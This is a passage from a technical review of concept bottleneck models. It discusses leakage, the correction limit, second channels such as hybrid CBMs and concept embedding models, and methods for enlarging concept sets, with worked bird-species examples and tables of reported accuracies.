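Espinosa Zarlenga considers the correction limit a decisive practical problem for strict models. He thinks a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use, and argues that some leakage can be benign. He adds that no model, strict or not, can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete concept set. This last claim seems overstated for hard CBMs, whose concepts do explain why the model answered "cat", even though they may not explain why the animal is a cat.

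Defenders of a strict bottleneck reply that the lost accuracy is useful information. Parisini and colleagues recommend adding concepts if the existing ones are inadequate, or concluding that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model. Mahinpei and colleagues treat a gap between soft and hard accuracy as a sign that the concept set may need revision. A leaky model hides that sign, as the ordinary CBM did on MPI3D.

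This sign is ambiguous, though. In Havasi and colleagues' bird experiment, the concept set was complete, but the hard CBM was still about three points less accurate than the best soft one because its detector treated the concepts separately. To isolate the effect of missing concepts, they propose a different completeness score, I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X), which is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts provide. The score is 1 exactly when the concept set is complete. In the earlier example of two bird species that differ in throat colour, it is 0.31, whereas the accuracy-based score was 0.5. They estimate it by training a second channel and comparing the model's predictions with and without what that channel learns from the image.

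Even an exact score doesn't identify the missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues rely on experts to do that, for example by splitting a broad concept into more useful ones. If the experts can't name the missing property, a developer who insists on a strict bottleneck must accept the lower accuracy or take Parisini and colleagues' other option of not using a concept-based model for the task.

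## The case for a second channel beside the concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should not accept either outcome. He expects nearly every real concept set to be incomplete, and he cites user studies in which people prioritized accuracy over interpretability. When the concepts are incomplete, an accurate model has to get the missing information, I(Y;X|C), from the input through a route other than the true concept values. The problem is how to add that route so that correcting concepts still works.

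He doubts that automatic concept discovery will remove the need for a second channel. Discovery works only for concepts people can put into words and a general-purpose model can recognise, which excludes many specialised tasks. He also points to language-model researchers, who try to isolate a concept in one part of the model's internal activity so they can change it without disturbing the rest. They treat the remaining information as unavoidable and concentrate on keeping it separate.

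Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "leakage". Espinosa Zarlenga uses the term for all such extra information, whether it sits inside a concept's representation or in separate units. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the correction limit, the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. But it exempts models with an openly declared second channel, because they can legitimately exceed that limit.

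### Where the missing information can go

Suppose there are four equally common species of bird, one for each combination of wing (striped or plain) and throat (red or white). If "striped wing" is the only concept, the correction limit is 50%.

A hybrid CBM adds units that have no concept labels. The label predictor takes them as input along with the concepts, and training adjusts them only to reduce the label error. Espinosa Zarlenga's main example has 500 such units beside 22 bird concepts. In the four-species task, some of the unlabelled units would have to encode the throat colour. A correction overwrites the wing value and leaves the other units unchanged.

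Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, put the extra capacity inside the concepts instead. For each concept, a concept embedding model (CEM) computes two lists of numbers from the image, cᵢ⁺ for "present" and cᵢ⁻ for "absent". It also estimates the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ cᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) cᵢ⁻.

A correction sets p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two lists.

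For example, let the two lists for "striped wing" be (1, 1) and (−1, 1) when the throat is red, and (1, −1) and (−1, −1) when it is white. The first number then encodes the wing and the second the throat. Suppose a red-throated bird has a striped wing, but the model assigns "striped wing" a probability of only 0.1. The label predictor receives (−0.8, 1) before the correction and (1, 1) after it. The correction fixes the wing and keeps the information about the throat, which would have been erased in an ordinary leaky CBM.

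### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls extra information benign if it meets two conditions. He splits each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into C̄ᵢ, the part a correction changes, and Rᵢ, the rest. R is all the Rᵢ together, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i".

- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual contains all the information about the label that is in the input but missing from the concepts.
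- Localization: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). The part that a correction changes tells the label predictor as much as the true concept would, even when the predictor already has everything else. The residual therefore can't hold a spare copy of the concept.

In the four-species example, the wing and the throat each provide one bit about the species, so both quantities should equal 1. Assuming a perfect wing detector, they depend on the residual as follows:

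| The residual holds | Bits the residual adds to the wing | Bits the wing adds to the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Throat colour | 1 | 1 |
| The species | 1 | 0 |

Only the throat-colour residual meets both conditions. The species residual fails localization, because it lets a label predictor ignore the wing.

Espinosa Zarlenga considers the two conditions necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable, but he doesn't claim that they guarantee useful corrections. The conditions describe the information available to the label predictor, and a badly trained predictor can still misuse it.

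As written, localization isn't strictly necessary either. Suppose there are only two species, and a bird belongs to species A if it has a striped wing or a red throat but not both. The wing alone gives no information about the species, so the right-hand side of the condition is 0. Once the residual supplies the throat colour, the wing determines the species, so the left-hand side is 1 bit. The condition fails, even though this model would be perfectly accurate and would respond correctly to every correction. Localization is better read as a ban on copying concepts into the residual than as an exact equation.

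### Training on corrected concepts

A label predictor trained only on the model's own concept estimates may not respond well when a person changes them. CEMs are therefore trained with RandInt, a procedure that corrects concepts at random. In each training pass, every concept has a fixed chance, often 25%, of being set to its true value. When a concept is corrected, the label error adjusts only the list that matches the true value, so the "present" list is trained on images in which the concept is present.

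In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues criticised RandInt for penalising a wrong label equally whether the model has received one correction or twenty, and for treating all concepts as equally likely to be corrected. Their replacement, the intervention-aware CEM, learns which concept to have corrected next and trains on sequences of corrections that it selects itself. An error after T corrections counts γᵀ times as much as an error before any corrections. With γ = 1.1, an error after ten corrections counts 2.6 times as much.

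Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 proposal is simpler and works with any concept-based model. It adds one term to the training objective, the label error after a full correction:

L_int = average of Loss( f(g(x | C := c)), y ).

Here g(x | C := c) is the representation of image x with every named concept set to its true value. The term needs only one more run of the label predictor per example, and it lengthened CEM training by about 10%. If the term's weight is very large, the result approaches independent training.

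He regards RandInt as an approximation to this loss, though it is a loose one. With 22 concepts, each with a 25% chance of being corrected, RandInt corrects five or six per pass on average, and all 22 about once in 18 trillion passes.

The link to sufficiency takes three steps. After a full correction, the label predictor receives the true concepts C and the residual R. With the usual logarithmic loss and a flexible enough predictor, the lowest loss it can reach is

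H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C), the information about Y that the residual adds to the concepts. This can't exceed I(Y;X|C), because the model computes the residual from the input. Minimising the loss therefore maximises sufficiency, provided that corrections leave the residual unchanged.

This proof doesn't cover localization, because a residual that holds the species also gives a loss of zero. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training should avoid that solution because of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler functions when several fit equally well. Under full correction, the true wing value is already available. If the label predictor uses it, the rest of the network has to learn only the throat. Otherwise, the network also has to detect the wing and store it a second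 time. He offers some indirect support for this hypothesis. When he applied the loss to 22 units of a black-box network, with no other concept training, the units came to track their assigned concepts moderately well.

Accuracy also favours the supplied wing value, which is always right, whereas a copy that the network extracts from the image is sometimes wrong. If the network misclassifies 5% of wings, a label predictor that relies on the copy makes errors that one using the supplied value avoids. But when the network detects the concept perfectly on its training images, as large networks often nearly do, only simplicity favours the supplied value.

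### A correction that moves the error

Verghese and colleagues prove that sufficiency and localization don't prevent harmful corrections. Their construction fits the four-species example. Suppose the residual combines the throat colour with the wing pattern that the detector reported. It is 1 for a reported plain wing with a red throat or a reported striped wing with a white throat, and 0 otherwise. The label predictor can work out the throat colour from the reported wing and the residual together.

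Now take a bird with a striped wing and a red throat whose wing the detector has reported as plain:

| | Wing value | Residual | Throat inferred | Right species? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | Plain | 1 | Red | No |
| Wing corrected, residual unchanged | Striped | 1 | White | No |
| Wing corrected, residual updated | Striped | 0 | Red | Yes |

In the second row, the correction fixes the wing and spoils the throat. If confusing the throats is a more serious mistake than confusing the wings, the correction does more harm than good, and the net harm has no upper limit. Yet localization holds exactly here, and sufficiency fails only slightly when the detector is good. With a detector that misjudges 1% of wings, the residual lacks 0.08 of the required 1 bit.

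The full-correction loss would discourage this particular code. If the residual held the throat colour instead, the model would be right just as often before correction and always right afterwards, so its loss would be lower. The construction is therefore a stronger objection to the two conditions than to the loss derived from them.

However, the loss does not directly constrain what happens when a person corrects only some of the concepts, so Verghese and colleagues add a second term. During training, a random set of concepts is given its true values, one more concept is corrected, and the term penalises any rise in the label error. This term adjusts the residual and the label predictor but not the concept detector, so training can't reduce the penalty by distorting the concept predictions.

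### Updating the residual after a correction

Marcou and colleagues' Residual Stochastic CBM (October 2026) instead changes the residual whenever a person corrects a concept. For each image, the model predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over the logits of the concepts, z_c, and of the residual units, z_r. The distribution has means μ_c and μ_r and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the logits vary together.

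When a person corrects every concept, the model applies the standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian:

new mean of z_r = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c),

new covariance of z_r = Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr,

where z_c now holds the corrected logits, set from training percentiles as in Koh and colleagues' models.

With one concept and one residual unit, the matrices become single numbers. For the bird in the table, let the model predict:

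- a wing logit with mean −1 and variance 2, so that "striped" has a probability of about 27%;
- a residual logit with mean 1 and variance 1.5, so that the residual is probably 1;
- a covariance of −1 between them.

A person enters "striped", which corresponds to a logit of 3, say. The wing logit has risen by 4, so the residual's mean changes to

1 + (−1 / 2) × 4 = −1,

and its variance falls to 1.5 − (−1)² / 2 = 1. At the mean, the probability that the residual is 1 drops from 73% to 27%. The model then samples a 0 or 1 for the residual and passes it to the label predictor with the corrected wing. The most likely result is the third row of the table, where the species is right. With a covariance of zero, the residual would have kept its mean of 1, as in the second row.

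For a white-throated bird, the same code would need a positive covariance, because a striped wing would then go with a residual of 1. The model can handle this because it predicts a separate covariance matrix for each image, but these matrices can be large. With 22 concepts and 20 residual units, each matrix has 903 distinct entries, and with 500 residual units it has more than 136,000.

Marcou and colleagues want residual units that depend on the concepts enough for corrections to reach them, but not so much that they merely repeat the concepts. They acknowledge that training may not produce such units. The predicted means already reflect any tendency for striped wings and red throats to occur together across photographs, so the covariance matters only if an error about the wing in a particular photograph would go with an error in the residual. If the model predicts no correlation between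 the two errors, correcting the wing leaves the residual unchanged, as in a hybrid CBM. Marcou and colleagues therefore also train with the full-correction loss, using the updated residual.

### Switching the second channel off during training

The Concept Reasoning Model (CREAM) of Kalampalikis and colleagues limits how much the model can depend on its second channel. A designer first draws a graph of which concepts may influence one another and which may influence each class. For photographs of clothing, the concept "tops" leads to the classes T-shirt, pullover and shirt. No other concept distinguishes these three classes, so the model has to use the second channel to do so.

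During training, CREAM switches the entire channel off at random. The label predictor must then rely on the concepts alone, which penalizes moving information about "tops" into the channel. Guide Labs treats the remainder in its language model similarly. Users can also switch the channel off in the finished model.

CREAM trains the label predictor to work without the residual, while the full-correction loss trains it to combine the residual with true concept values. The methods complement each other because a model that predicts well without the residual could still combine it badly with corrected concept values.

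### Accuracy that nobody can correct

None of these designs gives a person anything new to correct. Suppose that in the four-species task the model misclassifies 10% of wings and, independently, 10% of throats. A strict CBM is right 45% of the time, and correcting the wing raises that to 50%. With a residual that holds the throat colour, the model is right 81% of the time, and the same correction raises that to 90%. The correction helps more with the second channel because a correct wing is more often enough to get the species right. But the model still gets 10% of birds wrong because of the throat, and a person who can see the throat's colour has no way to enter it.

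She could in principle overwrite a residual unit, but she would need to know which unit holds the throat colour and which value means "red". When Mahinpei and colleagues tried an extra unit, the answer changed between training runs.

Debot and Marra conclude that a second channel is never interpretable, because training doesn't tie it to anything people understand. They add that a simple label predictor doesn't help. If one residual unit encodes the label and a linear layer reads it off, anyone can see how the model reached its answer, but the explanation is uninformative.

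Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that experts often explain their own decisions only partially. With an incomplete concept set, he argues, a strict model offers at best an equally partial explanation and is much less accurate. On the reduced CUB, his hybrid model identified 73% of birds before any correction, compared with 48% for a strict one. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for a species were the same in both models, close to the 4.5 for two strict models that differ only in their random starting point.

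That comparison shows that the hybrid model uses its concepts much as a strict model does. It doesn't show how much of the answer comes from the concepts, because 500 small weights on unnamed units can together contribute more to the answer than five large weights on concepts.

A hard CBM's concepts account fully for its answer, whereas a second channel hides some of the model's reasons. This matters most when the hidden reasons are bad ones, such as a background that happened to appear with one species in the training photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this concern is legitimate but sets it aside as a general problem of neural networks. It is still a reason for someone using concepts to check a model to prefer a strict bottleneck, which, if it is free of leakage, gives such a shortcut fewer ways to affect the answer.

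For each case, a user could compare the model's answers with and without the second channel, rather than committing to one version. To compute their independence score, Debot and Marra already run each model in a "bottleneck mode" that relies on the concepts alone. Where the two answers differ, information outside the named concepts decided the outcome, and correcting concepts may not be enough to fix it.

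## The case for enlarging the concept set

A second channel can make a model more accurate, but a person can correct only named concepts. In the four-species example, 10% of answers stayed wrong because nobody could correct the throat colour held in the residual. If "red throat" were a named concept, a person could correct it along with the wing, and the model would get every bird right. On this view, a low completeness score is a reason to look for the missing concept, name it and add it to the set.

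The oldest way to enlarge a concept set is to ask experts. In the infection example, a doctor might notice that many of the wrong answers concerned recently vaccinated patients and add "recent vaccination", the concept that raised the correction limit from 81.5% to 87.5%. The drawback is that every new concept needs a value for every training example. According to Skirzyński and colleagues, a task with m concepts costs m times as much to annotate. If annotators look at each photograph in CUB, one more concept requires 11,788 more judgements, and 112 concepts require 1.3 million. Much of the work on enlarging concept sets therefore tries to avoid using annotators.

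### Asking a language model

*Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) starts from a short list of concepts chosen by people, which for film reviews are acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography. ChatGPT then proposes more concepts in the same style and fills in missing labels.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, dropped the human list as well. Their method has four steps:

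1. Ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Delete concepts that are longer than 30 characters, that nearly repeat a class name or another concept, or that CLIP does not detect strongly in the training images.
3. Train a linear layer to turn an existing network's features into one score per concept, using CLIP's ratings of how well each image matches the concept's name as the target. Delete concepts whose scores follow those ratings poorly.
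4. Train a linear label predictor with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

The resulting sets ranged from 128 concepts for CIFAR-10 to 4,505 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Accuracy was 72.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the original network, and 74.3% on birds, compared with 76.7%. Recent papers still use the recipe. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) gives two of the same prompts to GPT-4. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a version to a collapsed-lung dataset that had no concept labels. GPT-4o proposes the concepts, and a CLIP model trained on medical images provides the labels.

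These small gaps in accuracy don't show that the lists are nearly complete. Tapli and colleagues count the label-free CBM among the all-linear designs that can be accurate even with meaningless concepts. They also found that the gap depends on which vision-language model scores the concepts. On ImageNet100, models with a non-linear concept detector were 1.2 to 5.7 percentage points less accurate than a linear classifier on the same features. The gap therefore doesn't depend only on the concept list, which also weakens Espinosa Zarlenga's inference that such gaps indicate missing concepts.

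### Turning a residual into a word

A language model writes its list without seeing which images the classifier gets wrong. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, started from the errors instead. They fitted a residual to what the existing concepts missed and then looked for words to describe it:

1. Collect a base set of words from a general concept library and a knowledge graph, and a larger pool of candidate words from descriptions of scenes. CLIP turns each word into a direction, and an image's score for that word measures how closely the image's embedding points the same way.
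2. Add about ten unnamed directions with random starting values. In each training step, first fit the label predictor on the base words alone. Then freeze it and adjust the unnamed directions, and the weights on them, to reduce the remaining error.
3. Remove one unnamed direction and add a new direction v to the named set. Apart from a penalty on the weights, training then minimises label error + 0.1 × (1 − average similarity of v to its five closest candidate words).
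4. Repeat until no unnamed directions remain.

The second term in step 3 is what makes v nameable. Without it, v would go wherever it helped the classifier most, as an ordinary residual does. Accuracy rose on all six of the datasets with human-annotated attributes:

| Images | Base words | With discovered concepts | Linear classifier on all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
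| Electronics | 77.1% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Fruit | 43.6% | 66.2% | 73.9% |
| Hairstyles | 14.3% | 38.6% | 49.2% |
| Vehicles | 75.5% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
| Birds (CUB) | 59.9% | 62.4% | 72.1% |

Average accuracy rose from 58% to 70%. On CIFAR-100, the model reached 67.9% with 15 discovered concepts, slightly above the 66.8% of a hybrid post-hoc CBM with an unnamed residual. Accuracy rose least on the birds, where a CBM trained on human-labelled attributes did better (65.1%). Shang and colleagues suspect that common words can't express the subtle differences between such similar classes, and they suggest using a specialised pool of candidate concepts.

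Two of the discovered concepts were "rough", which helped to separate hawthorns from peaches, and "nectar", which helped to separate honeybees from dragonflies. A person can judge whether a fruit looks rough, but nectar is rarely visible in a photograph, and the direction may be responding to flowers instead. It is unclear what someone should enter for a honeybee in flight. The similarity term pulls v towards five words but doesn't make it match any of them exactly, so a discovered concept can still carry information that its name doesn't cover. The gains in the table were also measured before any correction.

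### Choosing concepts first and naming them last

More recent methods take their concepts from a trained network and name them afterwards. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) argues that concept lists written independently of the training data can miss variation in that data. Its method extracts directions from an image encoder and has a multimodal language model label each one from the images that score highest on it. It keeps only the concepts that a language model rates as visible, useful for telling classes apart, and free of shortcuts such as the background.

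The closest successor to the incremental residual method comes from Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*. Their pool of candidates is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few active patterns from a large unnamed dictionary. They also train a black-box "teacher" on the same embeddings. Each round then adds one pattern:

1. Predict the teacher's outputs as well as possible from the patterns chosen so far. The part that remains unexplained is the residual, R.
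2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the regions that matter to the teacher's answer but not to the current model's.
3. Among the patterns active in those regions, add the one with the highest score ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists how active pattern j is on each image. The score is high if the pattern is active where the residual is large.

On a set of ten everyday classes, round 11 added a pattern for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. The patterns are named last. Few remain by then, so a program can test each name by generating or editing images to see, for example, whether the pattern depends on colour or shape.

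On five of six image datasets, the method needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier that used the whole dictionary. Its accuracy was within two points of the teacher's on all six. Stammer and colleagues point out that the method can agree with the teacher and still be wrong. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, the method will select the shortcut as a concept, although a person reviewing a few dozen concept names might notice it. Their experiments were not designed to test whether correcting these concepts helps.

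### True values that made robots harder to classify

Skirzyński and colleagues did test corrections on machine-made concept sets, using their fictional robots. They built three sets of twelve concepts. One kept the concepts that annotators might list from the training sample but let CLIP label them. For another, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the concepts. The last consisted of single words ranked by CLIP. They trained a label-free CBM on each set and then replaced its predictions with the true concept values:

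| Concept set | Before correction | Up to one concept | Up to three | All concepts | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' concepts, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% | −7.7 |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% | −4.8 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With human-style labels, the same kind of correction raised a standard CBM's accuracy by about 7 points on average. The first row is the most informative because it uses the same twelve concepts for which correction worked well before. The choice of concepts therefore can't explain the reversal, which leaves CLIP's labels and the label-free design as possible explanations.

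The other architectures tested on these sets did no better. Two of them lost between 3 and 17 points on average. Concept embedding models changed by at most 0.2 points, partly because the procedure selected only about 5% of robots for correction.

When a small 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, corrected every concept in the set a language model had written, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 41.1%, which is worse than guessing.

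### Correcting a model with its own answers

A correction to a label-free CBM supplies a concept's value, present or absent, and also replaces the detector's exact score with a standard high or low one, as in Koh and colleagues' models. To separate the two effects, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections on the same robots and concepts but entered the model's own answers, rounded to present or absent at a threshold of 0.5. For example, if the model gave "pointy feet" a probability of 0.6, they entered "present". The concepts' values stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from losing the exact score.

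The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. It covers only the robots that the procedure corrected, which is why the gains in the first two rows are so large.

| Concept set | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| From the rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| From the sample | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Annotators' concepts, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
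| Words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

On the machine-made concept sets, most or all of the loss occurred even though the model had received no new information. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models relied on leakage, which any correction erases, whether the value entered is true or false.

The control does not rule out that extreme scores caused errors even without leakage. The standard scores are more extreme than most of the scores the label predictor was trained on, and several extreme values together could produce wrong predictions. Under either explanation, the predictor was not responding to whether a concept was present, which is the only thing a person can enter. The extra loss of 3.4 points with CLIP's labels may come from labelling errors. If CLIP often mislabelled the feet, the predictor learned to rely on CLIP's version of "pointy", and entering the true value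 would make its predictions worse.

The same pattern appeared on real images. In the single training run on 25 bird species, a label-free CBM was 84.8% accurate before correction, more than twice as accurate as the CBM trained on the annotators' marks. After full correction, the label-free model was 44.5% accurate and the other model 70.6%. On Derm7pt's skin images, correcting up to two concepts lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 69.7% to 60.0%.

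Supporters of machine-made concepts can answer that the fault lies in how these models use their concepts and that stricter designs would fix it. Tapli and colleagues recommend a non-linear detector, though they say leakage in their own models needs further study. Stammer and colleagues' model can pass on only whether a pattern is active, which reduces leakage but usually requires more concepts to reach the same accuracy.

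### Cheaper labels

The robot example suggests that enlarging a concept set helps when the new concepts have reliable labels. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tries to get such labels without annotators. Its method learns concepts from a network, names them, and merges near-duplicates. It then shows a model grids of 25 images and asks whether each image has a given concept. Some of the images without strong signs of the concept are chosen because they closely resemble images that have it, so the labels cover hard cases as well as easy ones. To limit cost, the method labels only some of the images for each concept.

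This replaces a similarity score with a judgement that the concept is present or absent, the same form as a correction. It still depends on a model that can recognise the concept, so Espinosa Zarlenga's objection about specialised tasks also applies. The CLIP model for chest X-rays is a partial answer, since developers can train a labeller for a specialised field if enough images with text descriptions exist.

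### More values to check

A larger set also gives a person more to inspect. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, respond by ordering the concepts so that she can stop early. At each step they add the concept with the highest value of

I(cᵢ;Y) − average of I(cᵢ;cⱼ) over the concepts cⱼ already chosen.

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises repetition. After "red breast", for example, "red chest" adds almost no information, so bill shape might come next. The model has separate label predictors, all trained together, for the first 8 concepts, the first 16, the first 32 and so on.

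On the bird photographs, correcting the first 16 of 112 concepts gave 88.7% accuracy with the predictor built for 16 concepts, and correcting the first 32 gave 98.5% with the predictor built for 32. With the same corrections, the predictor for all 112 reached 83.0% and 91.9%, because its input mixed true values with uncorrected ones. The true values are typical of the species, so the figures are optimistic, but they show that a long concept list does not always require a long inspection.

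Chen and colleagues also state that ordering makes the expected number of checks proportional to log K instead of K, where K is the number of concepts. The proof assumes that each group of concepts is r times as large as the one before, and that the chance of needing the next group shrinks by a factor γ each time. The expected number of checks is proportional to log K only if γ = 1/r. If γ is smaller, the number stays constant as K grows, and if γ is larger, the number grows as K to the power 1 + log_r γ.

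When each group is twice as large as the one before, logarithmic growth in the number of checks requires γ = 0.5. The value fitted to the bird data was 0.964, and the fitted curve explained only 48% of the variation. If that value applies from one group to the next, the number of checks grows as K^0.95, which is hardly better than checking every concept. If it applies from one concept to the next, a misclassified bird needs about 26 checks on average.

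The analysis also assumes that the person stops correcting concepts as soon as the model's answer is right, but she could only tell when that happened if she already knew the species. In practice she would have to decide when to stop without knowing whether the answer was right, and she would also spend time checking birds that the model had classified correctly.

The result for celebrity faces is harder to trust. Accuracy at predicting whether a face counts as "attractive" became nearly perfect after three corrections. But "attractive" itself is first in the published ranking of concepts, so the first correction may have given the model the answer.

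Keeping the set small, as Stammer and colleagues do, also reduces the number of checks. Their model can also stop using more concepts once its confidence is high enough. It needed two for a photograph of a gorilla and 14 for a difficult one of a polar bear. However, some tasks need many more concepts. Classifying seven kinds of skin lesion took 135 concepts to reach even 90% of the model's full accuracy.

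### Causes without a name or an example

Some patterns help a classifier but have no clear description. Stammer and colleagues tested descriptions of concepts learned from text by having one language model describe a concept and another use the description to predict where the concept would be active. With their trained teacher, the correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.47 on news articles and 0.53 on medical abstracts. Both figures were higher than for the full dictionary, but a person relying on such a description would often supply a value that doesn't match what the concept responds to. They reply that people can check a few dozen names and fix the bad ones, but this would be much harder for the roughly 100,000 learned concepts in Steerling-8B.

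A cause that is absent from the data is even harder to add to the concept set. Nothing in the robots' training sample showed that six separate foot concepts were worse than "pointy feet", so looking for unexplained errors would give no reason to add the broader concept. The same applies to Stammer and colleagues' selection step, even if the dictionary contains the right pattern.

A language model could propose such a concept from general knowledge, since it doesn't need to see the sample. But the filter of Oikarinen and colleagues deletes concepts that CLIP doesn't detect strongly in the training images, and the version for collapsed lungs has a similar rule. The filter is reasonable because a detector can't learn a concept without examples, but it also removes concepts that might matter later.

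An expert who knows why the feet matter can do better by choosing a broader concept. The corrected CBM performed much better on unfamiliar feet when its set contained "pointy feet" than when it listed each familiar kind separately. The broader concept helps because a person can see that a foot is pointy even if she has never seen that kind before, and the label predictor already has a weight for the value she enters.

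## Whether corrections still work when there is a second channel

A broader concept such as "pointy feet" helps only if somebody thinks of it. If nobody does, a second channel may still carry the missing information, but corrections have to work alongside information that nobody can edit. Researchers dispute whether correcting a concept still changes the answer in models with a second channel, and whether the channel still supplies the missing information when the inputs differ from the training data.

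### Which leaky models respond to correction

Espinosa Zarlenga plotted intervention curves for leaky models on the reduced CUB, which keeps 22 of the 112 bird concepts. As more concepts were corrected, accuracy rose in concept embedding models (CEMs), in hybrids with few unlabelled units, and in probabilistic CBMs (ProbCBMs), which represent each concept as a probability distribution over lists of numbers. Accuracy stayed flat or fell in hybrids with 500 unlabelled units, in jointly trained CBMs that pass on logits, and in CEMs trained without random corrections.

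He published these curves only as graphs. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, the 2025 paper by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, gives exact accuracies for similar models with the same 22 concepts:

| Model | No corrections | 40% of concept groups | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM, probabilities | 56.5% | 65.4% | 79.6% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 48.9% | 34.5% | 29.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 70.7% | 73.3% | 77.2% |
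| ProbCBM | 60.6% | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Hybrid CBM, 50 extra units | 72.1% | 78.5% | 87.5% |
| CEM | 74.4% | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Intervention-aware CEM | 72.6% | 85.0% | 96.1% |

The hybrid with 50 extra units gained 15 points from correction, so the 500-unit version is unresponsive because its second channel is large, not merely because it has one.

Correcting concepts can fail to raise accuracy for two reasons. In a jointly trained CBM, every correction erases some leaked information. In a hybrid, that information survives, but the 500 units in the second channel can hold so much information about the species that the label predictor barely uses the concepts.

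When Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the test with all 112 concepts, corrections helped every leaky model, although they helped CEMs trained without random corrections very little. A complete set provides everything the label predictor needs, so training is probably less likely to produce a second channel. Corrections are therefore most likely to fail when the concept set is incomplete, which is also when a second channel is most useful.

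### What the full-correction loss changes

All the unresponsive models responded to corrections when Espinosa Zarlenga added the full-correction loss, which trains a model to give the right label once every named concept has its true value. He added it to joint CBMs, post-hoc CBMs with and without a residual, 500-unit hybrids, and CEMs without random corrections. For each model he chose the loss weight that gave the best intervention curve on validation images, so the results reflect some tuning.

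The 500-unit hybrid is the hardest case. When trained with the loss, it was far more accurate than a strict CBM before any correction (73.3% against 47.6%), and its detectors were almost as good (an average area under the ROC curve of 93.7% against 93.9%). After several corrections, it was more accurate than the strict model was with every concept corrected.

The loss also accounts for much of the similarity between the hybrid's largest weights and the strict model's. Without it, the two models shared an average of 2.0 of their top five inputs, down from 4.3. Five inputs picked at random from the hybrid's 522 would include about 0.05 of the strict model's top five on average, so the hybrid still gave some concepts large weights without the loss. Correcting those concepts had little effect, so similar weights are weak evidence that a model will respond to corrections.

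Espinosa Zarlenga applied the loss to 22 units of a black-box network. Even this network became more accurate when he entered true values into those units. The units predicted their assigned concepts with an average area under the ROC curve of 80.8%, well below that of a normal detector.

Marcou and colleagues found the same pattern in their Residual Stochastic CBM, which updates the residual whenever a person corrects a concept. Without the loss, a version with 20 residual units responded to correction, but a version with 500 hardly changed no matter how many concepts they corrected. With the loss, both versions responded about equally. The concept values were about equally accurate in all four cases, so the difference must come from how the label predictor used them. Espinosa Zarlenga is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.

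The loss can't preserve information that a correction overwrites. On the reduced AwA2, with nine concepts for 50 animals, joint CBMs trained with the loss started more accurate than strict ones but got worse as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concepts, because each correction replaced a leaky value with a true one, and true values alone support an accuracy of only about 76%.

Another problem is that on a small dataset, the residual can memorise the training images, which makes the full-correction loss low whether or not the label predictor uses the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga saw this risk with SUN, a scene dataset with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class. On SUN he also trained versions in which he randomly switched off 75% of the residual units, to push the label predictor towards the concepts.

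### Accuracy that the named concepts cannot explain

Marcou and colleagues measured accuracy before correction, using both the reduced and the full concept sets. The stochastic CBM in the table is their model without its residual.

| Model | Reduced CUB | Full CUB | Reduced AwA2 | Full AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 47.9% | 69.6% | 68.2% | 92.3% |
| Stochastic CBM | 49.0% | 71.3% | 68.4% | 91.9% |
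| CEM | 64.8% | 70.5% | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| Residual Stochastic CBM, no special loss | 64.4% | 70.9% | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| Residual Stochastic CBM, with the loss | 68.2% | 71.8% | 91.8% | 92.8% |
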